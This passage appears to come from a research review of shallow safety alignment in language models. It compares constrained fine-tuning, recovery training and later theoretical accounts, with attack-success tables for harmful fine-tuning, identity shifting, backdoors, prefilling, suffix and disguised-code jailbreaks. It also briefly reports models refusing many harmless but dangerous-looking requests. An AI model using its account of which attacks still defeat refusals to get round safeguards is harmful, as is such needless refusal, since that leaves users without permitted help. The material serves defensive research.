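In the main results, constrained fine-tuning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its loss and in adding a warm-up, the same gradual increase of the learning rate that had protected Llama 2 when it was trained on harmless data. An appendix separates the effects of the loss and the warm-up. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, after each kind of training.

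| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, triggered | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

On Samsum, the constraint alone barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR), from 23.4% to 23.1%, while the warm-up alone achieved nearly all of the reduction. On SQL, either was enough. Identity shifting needed both, and the constraint alone left the ASR at 69.6%, which was worse than the warm-up alone. The constraint accounted for most of the reduction only on the harmful examples and the backdoor.

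The algebra explains much of this. The weight starts at 1, so the constraint has no effect until the model has changed. With a full-sized learning rate, the first few steps can do serious damage before the weight falls. In the earlier measurements, a couple of steps on harmful examples were enough to weaken Llama 2's refusals. Qi and colleagues say they added the warm-up for this reason. They conclude that it helps, but that the improvement comes mostly from the new loss. That conclusion is reasonable for the results on the harmful examples and the backdoor, but not for those on Samsum.

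*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* reports an outside rerun with almost the same results. Constrained fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmful examples gave an ASR of 25.2% without the warm-up and 6.1% with it, while ordinary fine-tuning gave about 87% in both cases. On Samsum without the warm-up, the constraint lowered the ASR only from 22.1% to 20.0%. That paper proposes a rival defence, so its tests of older methods call for some caution, but these figures are close to the original ones.

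Careful training settings may therefore give ordinary customers with harmless data most of the benefit without reducing accuracy. Qi and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that recklessly chosen settings can cause unintended safety failures. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness after fine-tuning on selected harmless examples increased with the learning rate before levelling off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy.

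### Limits of the two methods

Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished model. They called this "inherently sub-optimal" and expected to try the method in a full alignment run if they could get suitable data. A full run might well work better, but they didn't test that, and their experiment covered only one model, with seven billion parameters.

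The retrained model also stayed vulnerable to an attack that disguises a harmful request as a programming task, though the ASR fell from 82.5% to 53.5%. One possible reason is that the model never detects harm in such a request while replying, which would make its ability to turn back of little use. Two other attacks, one using a cipher and the other a collection of prompts from the internet, had hardly worked on the original model and did not work at all on the retrained one.

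Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed many of the retrained model's refusals, raising its attack success rate (ASR) to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The backdoor attack still had an ASR of 80.0% when triggered. Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage. After training on Samsum, the retrained model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original, even without a warm-up. Deeper alignment therefore seems to make refusals more robust in general, but a determined attacker can still train them away at every depth. Combining recovery examples with constrained fine-tuning gave no consistent improvement over the constraint alone.

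Constrained fine-tuning protects a model only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead, so the method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers. It added only 5% to 7% to computing time in the paper's three timing tests.

Even when a provider has full control of fine-tuning, the protection depends on where the harmful material sits. The fixed settings protect the first five tokens of each training answer, and *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* tests data in which the harmful part can come later. On one such dataset, the constraint lowered Llama 2's ASR only slightly, from 77.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.7%. On another, it lowered the ASR from 42.2% to 20.3%. Both tests left out the warm-up, so the full method probably works better than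 these results suggest.

Qi and colleagues present both methods as "an initial step" and accept that attackers may adapt to them. They say they did not aim to stop every known attack, and that the experiments mainly support their argument for deeper alignment. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, reports similar caution from the two senior authors. Peter Henderson describes the trade-off between safety and usefulness as "a careful balancing act". That description fits the collapse in mathematics scores under the strictest constraint better than it fits the small losses from recovery training.

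Prateek Mittal, the other senior author, told O'Regan that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient. The programming attack and the harmful fine-tuning of the retrained model both support the claim that it is not sufficient. The experiments do not establish that it is necessary, because they show only that more depth helped one model, and some other kind of defence might work without it.

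## Later explanations and independent tests

Qi and colleagues informally explained shallow alignment by saying that training gives a model almost no practice at refusing after starting a harmful response. Two papers from 2026 formalize this kind of reasoning mathematically. If they are right, more training of the same kind will not make refusals much deeper.

### Why training stops teaching once harm is decided

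Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that lowers a model's expected harm while a KL penalty keeps it close to the base model. Every finished reply has a harm score between 0 and 1. Partway through a reply, the expected score is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

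$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. The second quantity in the covariance, called the score function, is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the token $y_t$ more likely. The contribution is large when the choice of token at that position makes a real difference to the expected harm.

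The proof splits a reply's harm score into its average and the change each token makes to the expected score. When the model picks the token at position $t$, the earlier changes are already fixed and the later ones average to zero, so only the change at position $t$ is left.

Suppose the third token of a reply determines whether the reply is harmful. With probability 0.1, the model picks a token that leads to a harmful answer (a harm score of 1). Otherwise it picks one that leads to a refusal (a harm score of 0). The score function for the harmful token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, is 0.9 if the model picks that token and −0.1 if it doesn't. Its covariance with the harm score is therefore 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 × (−0.1) = 0.09. By the fourth token, the expected harm is fixed at 1 or 0. Its covariance with anything is then zero, so training provides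 no signal to adjust the fourth token or any later one. Young calls the last position where the choice of token can change the expected harm the "harm horizon".

This exact result requires a strong assumption. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the third token can fully determine the harm score only if no later text could change it. A refusal at the twentieth token would then not reduce the score, and deep alignment would be unnecessary. A more useful, approximate version of the theorem limits the gradient at each position according to how much the expected harm depends on the choice of token there. If a model rarely switches to refusing after a harmful opening, later positions get a weak signal, but not necessarily zero.

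The formula also supports the informal argument without assuming a horizon. Its outer average is over openings that the model writes itself. If the model produces a harmful opening once in a thousand replies, anything it could learn from what follows that opening has a weight of 0.001. So as the model gets better at refusing from the start, it has fewer chances to learn how to recover from a harmful opening.

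Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". That is too strong for real models, which use the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can change later predictions too. Young accepts this in an appendix but argues that these changes are unrelated to harm. If so, an aligned model could differ from its base model deep in a harmful answer without being any more likely to return to a refusal. Young's paper is purely theoretical and does not test this prediction.

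Results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suggest that the prediction fails for at least one common method. Prefilling attacks succeeded 82% to 89% of the time on three models without safeguards, and 34% to 60% of the time after standard DPO. The theorem may not cover DPO, which trains on complete harmful replies from a dataset and so can lower the probability of harmful tokens at positions the model would seldom reach by itself.

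In practice, RLHF uses a reward model's estimate of harm, and Young notes that this estimate could itself have a short horizon. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the shared surname, makes this more plausible. They cut off the ends of preferred and rejected replies in general preference data, then trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. Training on the first half or less often worked as well as training on the full replies. On one large dataset, a reward model trained on a "40% truncated" version beat one trained on the full replies. But half of a long reply is far more than a few tokens, and a good first half may simply predict a good second half.

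Young's remedy is to add a penalty, at every position in a harmful text, for failing to produce a token that starts a refusal. Past the harm horizon, the best possible model satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of starting a refusal at that point, $p$ is the new probability, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $p_0$ is 0.001, a penalty of 5 raises the probability to about 13% and a penalty of 7 raises it to about 52%. Recovery examples put similar pressure on a model, and Young offers the penalty as a theoretical basis for them. The cost is a greater departure from the base model, which may reduce its other abilities.

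### Why the rest of a refusal teaches little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the base model can already finish a refusal once the reply has opened with one. During SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. An unexpected opening token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a gradient of size 0.99, while a predictable later token with a probability of 0.99 gets one of only 0.01.

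Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model assigns probability near 1 to every next token in both refusals and harmful replies. The gradient from those later positions is then small under SFT or DPO, so the first training step barely changes the predictions there. The probabilities stay near 1, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Real predictions are much less certain. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 256 refusals and harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had released. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a "soft" form of their assumption, since ordinary language usually allows several good next words.

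The difference matters, because a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half of the maximum pull. A refusal also has many more later tokens than opening ones, so together the later tokens could outweigh the opening. The theorem's limit on the learning rate $\eta$ shows the problem in another way:

$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is how far the base model's later predictions fall short of certainty, $\varepsilon_2$ is the largest change in them that still counts as shallow, $K$ is the number of training steps, and $\alpha$ and $G$ are constants. With $\varepsilon_2$ at 0.01, the numerator is 0.1 if the base model is certain and about 0.007 if its probabilities are 0.5, so the guarantee covers only about a fourteenth as much training in the second case. The theorem identifies a real tendency but does not show that it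 is strong enough to produce the shallowness that Qi and colleagues measured.

Young's theorem assumes that later tokens have no effect on harm, while the one by Lyu and colleagues assumes that they are easy to predict. Either assumption could hold without the other, and neither holds exactly in practice. In a recovery example, where a harmful answer suddenly turns into a refusal, the first token of the refusal is both unexpected and important for harm, so both theories predict that a model will learn something from it.

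Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose a third explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a 2026 conference paper. They argue that the training signal weakens at later token positions because early tokens depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. They give reasons for this but no formal proof. The argument does not rely on harm or predictability, and it would apply to any fine-tuning, not just safety training.

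One of their experiments is more informative than the argument. At each step of a reply, they compared an aligned Llama 3.1 8B with its base model and penalized the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. The penalty would have had no effect if the two models had made the same predictions after the opening, so the aligned model still differed from its base model in ways that mattered for safety, at least just after the prefilled text.

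### A retest of recovery training

Lyu and colleagues added the control model that the original recovery experiment lacked. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the original 256 examples in three ways: with plain refusals, with recovery examples, and with refusals interrupted partway through by harmful text. They then tested each model on HEx-PHI with harmful text at the start of the reply or later in it. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

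| Further training | At start, 50 tokens | At start, 100 tokens | Later, 50 tokens | Later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Recovery examples | 9.0 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| Harmful text placed later | 11.0 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The drop from 80.4% to 9.0% shows that the harmful openings produced the protection against prefilling, since training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Lyu and colleagues did not test the control model against adversarial suffixes, so it is unclear how much of the original improvement against suffixes came from training on plain refusals.

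Recovery training also gave considerable protection when the harmful text came later, but the attack success rate was still 22.3%. The model had apparently learned to recover mainly at the position where it had been trained to do so. Training with harmful text at later positions cut the rate to 3.4%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is not enough, and that a model should be able to stop harmful text wherever it appears. Their results fit that view, but their third method had another advantage. For each example, it tried 32 positions and trained on the one where the current model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text.

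In the retest, every recovery example began with 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues had varied the number from 0 to 100. The fixed length may explain why the protection weakened at 100 prefilled tokens, since attacks on the original model succeeded only 6.7% of the time with 160. The retest also used equal numbers of safety and ordinary examples, instead of one safety example for every four ordinary ones.

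The scoring was also cruder, because it counted any response as harmful, even nonsense, if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. The rates are therefore not comparable with those from the GPT-4 judge, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the large differences between rows.

The pattern held on two newer models. With 50 harmful tokens later in the reply, the ASR after recovery training was 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17.0% on Gemma-2-9b-it, compared with 2.5% and 2.1% after training on later positions. Against ordinary prefilling on Gemma, however, training on later positions did worse than recovery training, with an ASR of 18.1% compared with 13.5%. Lyu and colleagues report no scores for usefulness or needless refusals, so it is unknown whether the extra protection made either worse.

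Bach and colleagues also report that, with recovery training, the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of adversarial suffix attacks from 51.0% to 1.6%. The suffix figure for the original model had a spread of 42.9 points either way, but both rates fell, as in the 2024 experiment.

### Newer measurements of depth

Other researchers have made safety training reach further into a reply without using recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* orders DPO's pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the model's own answer before this training is already closer to the safe reply. Training runs in three stages, and each stage after the first compares the model with the one produced by the previous stage, whereas ordinary DPO compares it with a fixed copy of the starting model throughout.

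The staged method has a large effect on later tokens. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO's average suppression of 3.3 means that training made the tokens of an unsafe reply about 27 times less likely. The staged method's average of 9.0 means about 8,100 times less likely. But suppression at these positions grew 2.7 times, while total suppression over the whole measured stretch roughly tripled. The staged method therefore mostly increased suppression everywhere and did not shift the balance towards later tokens.

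That was still enough to help against prefilling. The attack success rate fell from 41.6% with standard DPO to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. These rates remain high for models that suppress unsafe tokens so strongly. One reason may be that the researchers measured suppression on replies similar to the training data, while the attacks used other requests. The main tests also started from models with their safeguards removed. With the ordinary releases, harmful replies were already rare and the gains were small.

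*Beyond Shallow Alignment* measures where refusal takes place inside the network, which is a different kind of depth. Its researchers trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected replies. On one set of harmful requests and attacks, Llama's ASR was 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. All three Llama models also refused between 34% and 60% of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

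The researchers looked for a method that would spread refusal across many components, keep safety separate from general ability, and let developers correct refusals with small edits. No method met all three criteria. Training with reasoning produced a distinct internal pattern in all three models, so the training method affects how refusal works. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needed pairs of replies and used a different number of prompts. The results also don't establish how well these models would recover partway through a harmful answer, since spreading refusal across a network does not necessarily extend it beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

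Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes it less clear what counts as the first few tokens of a reply. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters to assess a request's safety as they reason. Another model scored whether the reasoning identified the risk, the text stayed free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agreed, and the answer offered safe help.

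On a seven-billion-parameter model, they compared this with reinforcement learning that used a single reward for a safe response. Both methods produced safe answers almost 99% of the time on a benchmark that checks both reasoning and answers. But the reasoning passed in only 27.3% of cases with the single reward, compared with 77.9% with the four separate scores. This resembles another form of shallow alignment, since training with the single reward led to safe final answers but changed little of the text before them. It also fits Young's account, in which training affects the parts of a reply that can still change the score.

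Sun and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed high throughout their safety data and interpret this as a sign of deep alignment, but they do not specify whether the replies they measured were harmful or safe. High divergence along a safe reply may only mean that the model had learned a new way of reasoning about risk. Prefilling the reasoning with harmful text would test more directly whether the model can recover, but the attacks they report use rewritten requests and adversarial suffixes.
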